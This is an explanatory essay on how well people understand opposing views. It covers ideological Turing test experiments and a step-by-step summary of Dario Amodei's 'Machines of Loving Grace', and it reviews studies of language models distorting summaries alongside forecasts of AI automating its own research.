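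The readers did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. The team measured this with d-prime, a statistic that compares how often people call genuine statements real with how often they call fakes real. Someone who says "real" to 60% of both scores zero, and these readers scored close to zero. They believed too many statements overall, although Democrats were suspicious of anything supposedly written by a Republican, whether or not it was genuine. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

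Individual writers couldn't judge their own performance either. As a group they correctly predicted how many readers would believe them, but each writer's prediction had almost no relation to how well that writer did. Strong partisans imitated the other party as well as moderates did, and having friends or neighbours from that party made little difference.

Mastroianni and colleagues conclude that both parties understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. The readers may instead have been poor judges. Nichols tried several kinds of software on the same statements. One statistical model identified about 70% of them correctly, and adding BERT, an early language model, improved on that, so the fakes did differ from the genuine statements in ways that people missed. GPT-4, which the team tried in May 2024, labeled even more fakes as genuine than the human readers did. If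 readers miss that much, a writer can pass as a member of the other side with only a shallow knowledge of its views.

### Two experiments that found misrepresentation

In the oldest of these experiments, Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would. A second group of hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side. This description comes from Clark McCauley, whom Caplan quotes on EconLog (2013).

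Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. Doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, but hawks barely exaggerated, and McCauley calls the effect "neither large nor consistent". Dawes and his colleagues considered two explanations. Moderate opinions may be harder to take in and remember, or people may exaggerate because an extreme opponent is easier to dismiss.

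A commenter on EconLog suggested a third explanation, that outsiders may accurately describe a different group from the people who use the label for themselves. He thought of libertarians as people who agreed with Caplan's blog. The economist Greg Mankiw, who has also called himself a libertarian, would find that description too extreme. Similarly, a writer who describes "AI sceptics" may be thinking of the ones who post most, and a quieter sceptic would not recognise herself in the description.

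In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid Americans on both sides of the dispute over ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law, according to how well they described the most common arguments for and against it. He then used language-processing software to compare their imitations with genuine arguments. Participants had a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' views, and their imitations were generally less extreme than the real arguments. Politically sophisticated participants were better than others at describing their own side's views, but no better at describing their opponents'.

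This finding should worry well-read people in the AI debate, because it suggests that people can become more expert on a subject without understanding those who disagree with them any better. It also shows that a critic can misstate a view by softening it. Someone who tells a newspaper that worried researchers "have some concerns about safety" misrepresents a researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone.

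### Why the results differ

Mastroianni's team and Yeomans reached opposite conclusions about how well people describe views they reject, though their results partly agree. In both experiments, readers had trouble telling imitations from genuine text, but software found differences between them. Mastroianni's team concluded that the writers passed because it relied on human readers' judgments, while Yeomans compared the texts themselves and concluded that the imitations fell short.

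The topic may also matter, which Mastroianni suggests is one reason Yeomans's participants did badly while the British ones did well. Almost every American adult has heard what Democrats and Republicans stand for, and Brexit dominated British news for years, but to reproduce someone's case against a health insurance law, a person needs some idea of what the law does. Mastroianni also suggests that results may differ because the earlier teams asked people to list arguments, whereas his asked for a whole statement. That can't explain why Yeomans's results differ from the British team's, since both asked for arguments.

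The format still affects what a pass means. Listing three reasons requires remembering what the other side usually says, and a 100-word statement must also sound like a real person wrote it. Neither task requires the writer to know how the reasons fit together or which ones the conclusion depends on. Mastroianni thinks fakers might do worse if they had to write 1,000 words, though he notes that genuine believers might also stop sounding convincing at that length.

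Other researchers ask people how many of their opponents hold a given opinion, and usually find large mistakes. Mastroianni cites work in which Democrats underestimated how many Republicans think sexism exists, and Republicans overestimated how many Democrats want open borders. Someone can know the reasons for a view and still be wrong about how common it is. Mastroianni also suspects that researchers choose questions likely to produce big errors, and that some people answer them just to show that they dislike the other party. But there is other evidence that people exaggerate how far they are from their opponents. *In Political Judgment, Contrast Is Stronger Than Assimilation*, which covers how Americans judged presidential candidates from 1972 to 2020, reports that people exaggerated their distance from candidates they disliked more than their closeness to candidates they favoured.

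All of these experiments also left out the hour of questioning by judges in Caplan's design. LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* describes passing as a sign of understanding the opposing ideology "on a deep level". That may be true of someone who passes after an hour of questions, but it is hard to claim for someone who wrote a paragraph. One reader of Experimental History objected that nobody can tell whether a person who writes "I am a Republican" is one, since anyone can write that sentence. Another reader, who took the web version of the test, spotted one genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a local anecdote, clues that had little to do with politics.

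Letting judges ask questions would make the test harder, because they could ask about a person's cruxes. Suppose Owen pretends to share Ines's view and a judge asks whether he would stop worrying if companies gave their models only to trusted customers. Ines would say no, but Owen, who thinks her worry is about criminals, would probably say yes. Mastroianni cautions that judges might not know what to ask, and that everyone may look suspicious under questioning.

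### What arguing the other side does to a person

Imitating an opposing view might change the person who does it, even if it is a poor measure of understanding. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) tested this with 203 people, mostly students, at a large American university. Participants were randomly assigned to defend their own position or the opposite one on topics including abortion law and Covid rules, and spent 25 minutes preparing a case. Some then debated by anonymous chat for another 25 minutes, while others wrote an essay. Each debate paired two people who privately agreed on the issue, one of whom pretended to disagree. Fellow participants judged who had the better argument and who was faking, and a participant had to succeed on both counts to win.

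The researchers did not randomly assign people to debate or write. They ran the debates in 2023 with 151 people and the writing sessions in 2024 with 52, so any difference between the two could come from the year. Only about half of the 52 writers argued for the opposite side.

Before the session, right after it, and two to six weeks later, the participants rated their feelings towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue. Those who wrote for the opposite side warmed by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) right after the session, but the effect had vanished by the follow-up. Those who debated for the opposite side warmed by 0.26 standard deviations right after the session and 0.37 at the follow-up.

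Gamba and colleagues conclude that debate produces more lasting goodwill. The evidence for this is weak, because people who debated for their own side also warmed slightly. The difference between the two groups of debaters was 0.11 immediately and 0.21 later, and the uncertainty ranges for both include zero. Meeting an opponent in a civil conversation may explain some of the warming. No group answered the surveys without arguing for anything, so we can't tell from the study how much feelings would have changed anyway.

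Opinions moved more than feelings. Immediately afterwards, people who wrote for the opposite side had shifted by 0.91 towards it or the middle, and those who debated for it by 0.61. At the follow-up weeks later, the shifts were still 0.73 and 0.50. Among the writers, arguing for the opposite side moved opinions clearly more than arguing for their own at both points. Among the debaters, the difference was clear only immediately afterwards.

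Participants who convinced the judges didn't change their own opinions more than the others did, and those who won on both counts changed slightly less, if anything. The researchers infer that preparing the case matters more than performing it well. Only 20% to 36% of participants, depending on the group, were willing to do it again without pay. Participants had also said beforehand that they were willing to discuss the topic, and they could use language models to prepare, so someone who hates argument might respond differently.

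The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether people understood the other side better or ended up closer to the truth. Someone who spends an hour writing the case for a false view may come to believe it a little more. A forecaster who tries the exercise on AI would be wise to write down her probabilities first and check afterwards whether a new reason justifies any change.

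### How an audience reacts to a misstatement

Daniel Dennett recommended restating an opponent's view before criticising it, partly because he expected this to make the opponent more receptive. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports three experiments, with 200 people in each, on how restating an opponent's view affects bystanders. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. The second speaker restated those arguments accurately, misstated them, or ignored them, and then gave an argument for the other charity that was the same in every version.

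Misstating the arguments made the second speaker seem less trustworthy. On a seven-point scale, it lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.39 points compared with restating the arguments accurately and by 0.35 compared with ignoring them. The differences in perceived reasonableness were larger, at 0.74 and 0.67. But misstating the arguments made no clear difference to how persuasive people found the speaker or which charity they would choose. Younis suggests that people thought the speaker had behaved unfairly but did not think worse of the argument for the second charity.

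Accurate restatement did no better than saying nothing about the opponent's arguments on any of the measures. This only partly tests Dennett's advice. The second speaker restated the opposing arguments but never rebutted them, and Younis points to earlier research in which messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Dennett also had in mind the effect on the opponent, who wasn't one of the raters.

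The readers in these experiments had the original arguments in front of them. Someone who reads about a view only in a critic's column doesn't have them, so the critic may face no consequences for misstating it.

Earlier work fits this explanation. Younis describes an experiment by Bizer and colleagues (2009) in which people chose between two invented candidates for public office, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man had no effect overall, but it helped the candidate when readers thought the election was in a distant state and so had little reason to read carefully. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. In studies in French, Schumann and colleagues found that readers agreed less with a speaker who used a straw man than with one who gave a similar message without it. Readers found the straw man even less acceptable when the word "puisque"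 ("since") introduced it, perhaps because they then noticed that the speaker was attributing a claim to someone.

### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite of what one believes is a much easier exercise that needs neither an opponent nor a judge. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One of their two experiments looked at how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told some participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

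Telling people to be fair may do little, because people who judge unfairly usually think they are already being fair. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do. For example, a reader who expects rapid AI progress sees a study in which programmers work no faster with AI, and she notices that the sample was small. She can then ask whether she would have minded the sample size if the programmers had worked twice as fast. If not, she has found a bias without first having to believe she was biased.

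The method also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a figure they have just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested experts in a real-world setting and found that listing arguments against the figure reduced the effect. This matters for AI forecasts because readers often see someone else's date or probability before forming their own.

People who consider the opposite still have to think of the opposing reasons themselves, and nobody from the other side checks those reasons. Owen could do the exercise faithfully and think only of reasons involving pathogens. It can make him judge a study more evenly, but he can't learn from it what Ines believes.

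### The missing experiment on AI

Most of these experiments used familiar political disputes, and the straw man studies used charities and invented candidates. Mastroianni attributes his participants' success to how often Americans hear about the two parties. Far fewer people have heard the reasons for and against expecting superintelligence, and some of those reasons depend on technical ideas. If familiarity explains the good results on Brexit and party politics, people should be less accurate when they describe opposing views on AI. The ObamaCare experiment fits that expectation, but one experiment on another subject is weak evidence.

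Nobody appears to have published an ideological Turing test (ITT) on views of AI's future, even though the idea is popular among people who argue about the subject. GreaterWrong's *ideological turing tests* page, which collects posts from the forum LessWrong, lists the results of a test on vegetarianism from 2015, a report on a trial run from 2018 and an account of a meetup from 2023. It also lists a 2024 post in which one writer guesses at the vision of the AI company Conjecture, but without judges to test the guess. Researchers have had forecasters who disagree about AI try to persuade one another, which is a different exercise.

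*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts on their disagreement. To show how far estimates diverge, it cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. A survey can record his estimate alongside a colleague's much lower one. To test whether either could explain the other's view, someone would have to ask each to write the other's case and show the results to people who believe it.

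## How to summarise a source you disagree with, step by step

Nobody needs an experiment to find out how well they understand one opposing text. They can summarise it and then check the summary against what the author wrote. These nine steps guard against the mistakes that Walton, Aikin and Casey describe:

1. Choose a text that people who hold the view point to themselves, and note its date. This rules out a weak man, and the date shows what the author could have known.
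2. Write down the author's definitions before the claims. A true claim can become false when a reader supplies a different definition.
3. Separate descriptions, predictions and prescriptions. Each needs different evidence, and a reader may accept a forecast while rejecting the policy that goes with it.
4. Write the argument as numbered premises. Assumptions that the author never defended then become easier to see.
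5. Mark how confident the author is in each claim. A summary that drops a "might" is already on the way to a straw man.
6. Write down what the author says would change their mind. These are the author's cruxes, and arguing about anything else is unlikely to move them.
7. List what the author concedes. Otherwise a critic may go to great trouble to prove something the author has already granted.
8. Restate the view without your own vocabulary, because a critic's terms often contain the critic's verdict.
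9. Show the result to someone who holds the view or, failing that, compare it with the author's replies to critics. This is as close as most readers can get to Dennett's opening rule.

### The text and its terms

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with advanced AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the essay is long, hopeful and easy to caricature. He still points readers to it, and his 2026 follow-up on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats its definition of "powerful AI".

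The essay dates from October 2024, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. The date matters because a reader in December 2026 could easily take that line for a forecast about this month, when he meant it as the early end of a wide range, two years ahead.

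By "powerful AI", Dario Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work, and can work on tasks for weeks without supervision. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His best-known forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after such a system arrives, so a reader who thinks he means ordinary chatbots will expect the predicted changes too early. He also avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype, so a careful summary would avoid it too.

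The essay mixes several kinds of statement. Amodei describes how biologists have made discoveries in the past and predicts how much faster powerful AI could make them. He also recommends that democracies form a coalition to stay ahead in AI, partly by blocking their rivals' access to chips. A reader could believe everything he writes about biology and still oppose the coalition.

He also states hopes, which readers can mistake for predictions. For example, he mentions economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, but calls it "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". Reporting that figure as his forecast would misrepresent his view.

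### The argument as premises

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
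- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly.
- Humans impose constraints, through laws, habits and governments. He gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact than they might have had.
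- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

He expects these factors to limit powerful AI heavily at first. He thinks it will eventually find ways round many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or by helping to improve the clinical trial system. He doesn't expect the obstacles to disappear completely, and he treats physical laws as absolute.

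His argument about biology then runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon. He assumes this for the purposes of the essay and doesn't argue for it.
2. A few discoveries, mostly tools and techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of progress in biology. Scientists make about one a year.
3. These discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few people often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and they often began as small projects with little money.
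4. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.
5. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast.
6. Experiments and clinical trials cause delays that nobody can remove entirely, but trials go much faster when a drug works very well.
7. In the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, powerful AI could therefore bring about the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100.

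The conclusion is the tenfold speed-up multiplied by 5 to 10 years. Amodei asks why the speed-up shouldn't be a hundredfold, and his answer is easy to leave out of a summary. He very much doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but is open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10. He is thinking of a fixed delay, which makes these views consistent even though both cases would require at least 100 times the normal rate. Suppose the shortest useful chain of experiments takes three years, however clever the researchers are. Nothing that depends on it could be finished in one year, but thousands of chains could run side by side over ten years.

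### Confidence, changes of mind and concessions

Amodei calls the whole essay a set of guesses and says that everything in it "could very easily be wrong". He is much more confident about some parts than others:

| Subject | What he expects after powerful AI | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years | His "basic prediction", with details that he expects to be wrong |
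| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | A guess, made on the same grounds as for biology |
| Poor countries | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries in 5–10 years | Optimistic about health, "hopeful, though not confident" about unprecedented growth |
| Democracy | AI could help either side | Sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy |
| Work | People stay economically useful for some time, after which the economy needs a new design | Says he lacks clear answers |

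He gives no probabilities, so nobody will be able to score his calibration from this essay.

Amodei doesn't list what would change his mind, but he comes close when he explains why talent matters so much in biology. He says that if discoveries came from random search, lengthy experiments might be the real limit. So if a historian of science showed that most of his examples came from luck and patience, that would weaken his forecast. A reader who records this as a crux should mark it as an inference, since Amodei never says he would give up the conclusion.

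He concedes more than his reputation suggests. He grants that mathematicians and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years had less effect than people hoped, and that clinical trials are too slow. He admits that AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. In a footnote on recursive self-improvement, he says he thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will still limit what intelligence can achieve.

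In the main text, he rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social factors set the pace. He realises that this view might look like a straw man, so in another footnote he names Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias as writers who have raised it as a serious concern, and adds that he doesn't think they fully hold it.

### The restatement

A summary in neutral words might read like this:

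> Amodei thinks that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could arrive within a few years, though it may take much longer. He expects slow experiments, missing data, complexity, human institutions and physical laws to limit it heavily at first. Over time, he expects it to work around many of these limits. In biology and neuroscience, where he thinks talent is scarce and matters most, he guesses that such AI could do 50 to 100 years of human work in 5 to 10 years. He is less sure that it would make poor countries rich, and he doesn't expect it to favour democracy unless people work for that. He is describing what could happen if things go well.

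The paragraph leaves out "hype" and "science fiction", which his critics might use. It also leaves out his own phrase "country of geniuses", because someone can repeat a catchphrase without understanding the argument.

Few readers can show their summary to Amodei, but he has answered critics in public. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Patel asked him whether people use slow diffusion to excuse what the models can't do, and later whether regulation would destroy AI's benefits. On diffusion, Amodei answered that companies adopt AI fast, but not infinitely fast. That fits the summary's claim that he expects obstacles to slow AI down without stopping it.

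### Testing a rival's label

A summary like this one can also show whether someone else has described the author fairly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart attitudes to AI on a two-by-two grid. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The top left is "technological determinism", the view that "superintelligence will unilaterally transform society by ...". The bottom right holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. The researchers place themselves at the top right, taking both AI and bottlenecks seriously, and add four theses of their own.

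They write that many AI chief executives express technological determinism, for instance by predicting that a century of progress will be compressed into the next few years. The word "compressed" links to Amodei's essay. They add that this view often ignores organisational, regulatory and societal bottlenecks.

Amodei would almost certainly reject the label. He says it is false that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects bottlenecks to weaken over years but never vanish completely. The word "unilaterally" doesn't fit his chapters on poverty and democracy, where he says repeatedly that the outcome depends on what people do. The sentence about a compressed century also leaves out that he was writing about biology and neuroscience, and that his timeline starts only when powerful AI arrives.

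Kapoor and colleagues' example from medicine fits Amodei even less well. They imagine a determinist claiming that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and an opponent replying that clinical trials take years. They complain that neither side pays close attention to whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by computer simulation. Amodei discusses this question. He blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work and therefore need huge trials, points out that regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months, and suggests that better experimental models or simulations could reduce the number of attempts.

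The determinism label is still partly fair. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless its risks derail everything, and that market forces drive it. He also summarises his own forecast as a whole century of biology and medicine in "a few years", so his critics didn't invent the phrase. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they reject determinism because a technology's social effects come from how people interact with it and can't be predicted from the technology alone. Their example was AI companions, which surprised most observers. By that standard, Amodei's list of diseases that could be gone 7 to 12 years after 2024 looks rather deterministic.

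Amodei's argument is also weakest on the question that interests them most, which is how quickly hospitals, regulators and governments would change. He argues in some detail that talent limits biological discovery, but says much less about these institutions. The Covid vaccines are a favourable example, since governments were desperate for them. He himself says that biomedicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used, which makes it a poor guide to other fields.

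Kapoor and colleagues could have written that Amodei expects very capable AI to overcome most obstacles in biology within 5 to 10 years, and that they think he underestimates how slowly institutions change. He would probably accept the first half as his view and could argue with the second. The two-by-two chart cannot show this, because it presents a disagreement about how fast bottlenecks can be overcome as one about whether people take them seriously.

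Critics who wrote that the view "often" ignores bottlenecks also deserve an accurate summary. Their claim is about a group of people, so a reader who reported that they had accused Amodei of ignoring bottlenecks would be turning a criticism of the group into a criticism of one member.

### What to do about interests

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI, so he gains if people believe AI will cure cancer. That is a good reason to check his claims, especially those that would help Anthropic if believed. One is his statement that AI's development seems inevitable, which makes any attempt to stop companies like his look pointless. Another is his plan for a coalition of democracies, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors.

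But "he says this because he sells AI" leaves out what he thinks and why, and it would fit just as well if he had predicted 20 years of progress or 500. People with no stake in the result can check his premises, and whether those premises are true doesn't depend on who owns shares in Anthropic. For example, he says scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing.

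Amodei says he and Anthropic have mostly talked about AI's risks, partly because companies that praise its benefits can sound like propagandists. A suspicious reader could say that talking about risks is also good for business. But if a business motive can explain both the warnings and the promises, it doesn't help readers decide which to believe.

How people spend their money is sometimes better evidence of what they believe than what they might gain. Fortune (2026) reported that Patel had asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't spend more aggressively on computing, given Amodei's predictions. Amodei replied that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Someone who thought AI would remove every obstacle on a known date would have less reason to be so cautious. His caution suggests that he means what he writes about obstacles and uncertain timing, but the evidence is modest because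 a prudent executive might act the same way for ordinary reasons.

The same rule applies to his critics. Kapoor and colleagues used their chart to announce a new non-profit research organisation, STABL, which belongs in the quadrant they call missing. They therefore have a reason to make that quadrant look empty and its neighbours look extreme, although they acknowledge that other organisations work there. This is a reason to check where they put people on the chart, as the comparison with Amodei's essay did, but it doesn't make their argument about institutions wrong.

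### Language models as summarisers

Many readers would now have a language model write the whole summary. Researchers have found that models tend to make the mistakes this procedure is meant to prevent, though most of the models they tested are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

Language models often broaden a source's conclusions when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about particular patients into a general truth, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did best. When several models summarised medical articles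 that experts had summarised for other doctors, the models' odds of making a broad generalisation were nearly five times the experts'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely.

Language models also change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single scientific findings in the style of The New York Times. Five models changed the degree of certainty in 44% to 75% of their rewrites. Journalists changed it in 24% of their news stories about the same findings, though they may have had other information. The larger models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 46% and 56% of their rewrites. When the five models rewrote whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain.

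These rates are approximate because another model did the judging, and the people who checked its work often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty. This reduced the changes in the news task from 64% to 42%, and made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. A user who gives that instruction should still expect errors in both directions.

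*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also found that most of the small or old models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews, for example from neutral to positive, in about 15% of summaries. One did so in 34.5%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models altered the meaning of people's essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Heavy use of models also led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. A model may soften an author's extreme view, as Yeomans's participants did with their opponents' views.

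A model asked to argue the other side without a source text may miss many of the arguments people make. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays from New York Times debates with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% for the models. When asked for as much variety as possible, a typical model still found only about half of the arguments people had made. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments made by several people, but only 68% of those made by just one person.

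Kim and colleagues also gave the models a writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that writer's point of view. The models' supporting reasons still varied much less than people's. The models generally gave abstract reasons, while the human writers preferred specific cases. A model given only Amodei's conclusion might defend it with general remarks about innovation and leave out CRISPR's 25-year delay, which is part of his evidence that talent is the limit.

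The wording of a request can also affect which side a model supports. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's political terms with the other's reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for three closed ones. A user who asks why Amodei is a technological determinist is telling the model to assume that he is one. It's also wise for users to keep their own politics out of the request. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports that four older open-weight models accepted arguments more readily from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The study measured how models respond to arguments, so the effect on summaries is uncertain.

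A model can still save a lot of time. It can find every passage in which Amodei defines a term or admits a difficulty, and quote each one so the reader can look it up. It can also draft the numbered premises and suggest texts that people on one side recommend. But the reader needs the original to copy the definitions, mark the author's confidence and check that no concession is missing. Amodei put his view of RSI in a footnote, which a short summary could easily leave out.

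*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a short checklist that helps with this comparison. Among other things, it covers whether a summary has dropped words such as "may" and "suggests", turned a speculative idea into a fact, or credited one person's claim to a wider consensus. "Experts predict that AI will double the human lifespan" makes all three mistakes, since Amodei wrote that this might seem radical and was speaking for himself.

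The last step is to have someone who holds the view read the summary, and a second model can't replace that person. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote down their opinions on public questions and then rated summaries of what many others had written. General-purpose models rated the same summaries after being given each person's opinion, but their ratings correlated only weakly with that person's (below 0.4). The 18 models tested as summarisers also represented minority opinions slightly less well than others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who asks a model what "the sceptics" think will therefore probably get the most common sceptical view, so it helps to look up the unusual ones by name.

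## Views that expect superintelligence soon

People who expect superintelligence within the next few years recommend everything from cautious competition to a worldwide ban. They largely agree, though, about how it would come about. Most of them would probably accept this version of the argument:

1. AI has become steadily more capable as companies have used more computing power and better training methods, and there is no reason for this to stop at human level.
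2. AI research is itself work that AI can learn to do.
3. Once AI does most of that research, progress speeds up.
4. The resulting systems could get round many of the barriers that slow ordinary technologies.

Accepting these premises doesn't commit anyone to a date, or to a view about whether the outcome will be good.

### Rising capability

For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. By its figures, training GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. It also uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how long a skilled person would need for the coding tasks that AI can complete. That time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

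The reasons for expecting AI to pass human level are older. *The Problem*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted to LessWrong in August 2025, points out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. It adds that the birth canal limits the size of human brains, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips.

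Narayanan and Kapoor object that an AI's test scores are a poor guide to whether it can do a job. According to Asterisk, they think an AI could beat every human at a standard test of fixing software bugs and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is a gap between test scores and job performance and allowed time for it in their forecast, but they think the gap is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

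Other critics expect deep learning, the current approach to AI, to hit a wall. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo replies that AI has overcome, within a couple of years, every barrier the critics named. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. But he expects this to matter less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. The critics' poor record is a good reason to doubt the next critic who confidently predicts a wall, though it can't show that there isn't one.

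### Automating AI research

The argument for an early date depends mostly on AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, estimates when AI will take over the coding part of that research. They start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially.

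Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The remainder (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The starting figure is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 on average. But starting the same calculation from 1.2 gives about 33 months, only a year longer.

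The doubling time matters more, because the wait would double if it were ten months. The evidence for it comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this affects the trend only if they exaggerate more than they used to. They might, since people who use a tool more often can become more enthusiastic about it.

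The best objection to the second premise is that research is more than coding. Somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. The *AI 2027* team agrees that this skill is hard to train, because results arrive slowly and there is little data to learn from. They expect automated programmers to solve this by quickly building training exercises for whatever skills AI still lacks. The 2026 update also mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Choosing a line of research that may take years to produce results is harder to test, and may be harder to train.

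For the third premise, the *AI 2027* team uses a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. Their scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help programmers | 1.5 |
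| January 2027 | Almost match the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform every human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with the best humans still adding something | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which makes up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast as usual.

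AI 2027 already accounts for two limits that sceptics will raise, which are that extra researchers are little use if they all have to wait for the same chips, and that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI by September 2027. The AI is better than any human researcher, and each copy thinks about 50 times as fast as a person. Together, the copies speed up algorithmic progress only 50 times, because the experiments need chips.

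The team handles diminishing returns with another calculation. Suppose human researchers would run out of improvements after another 5 to 10 years. With a multiplier of 100, AI researchers would run out after 18 to 37 days. Progress would then level off, but the company would already have 5 to 10 years' worth of improvements. The argument depends on a short burst like this, not on progress accelerating forever.

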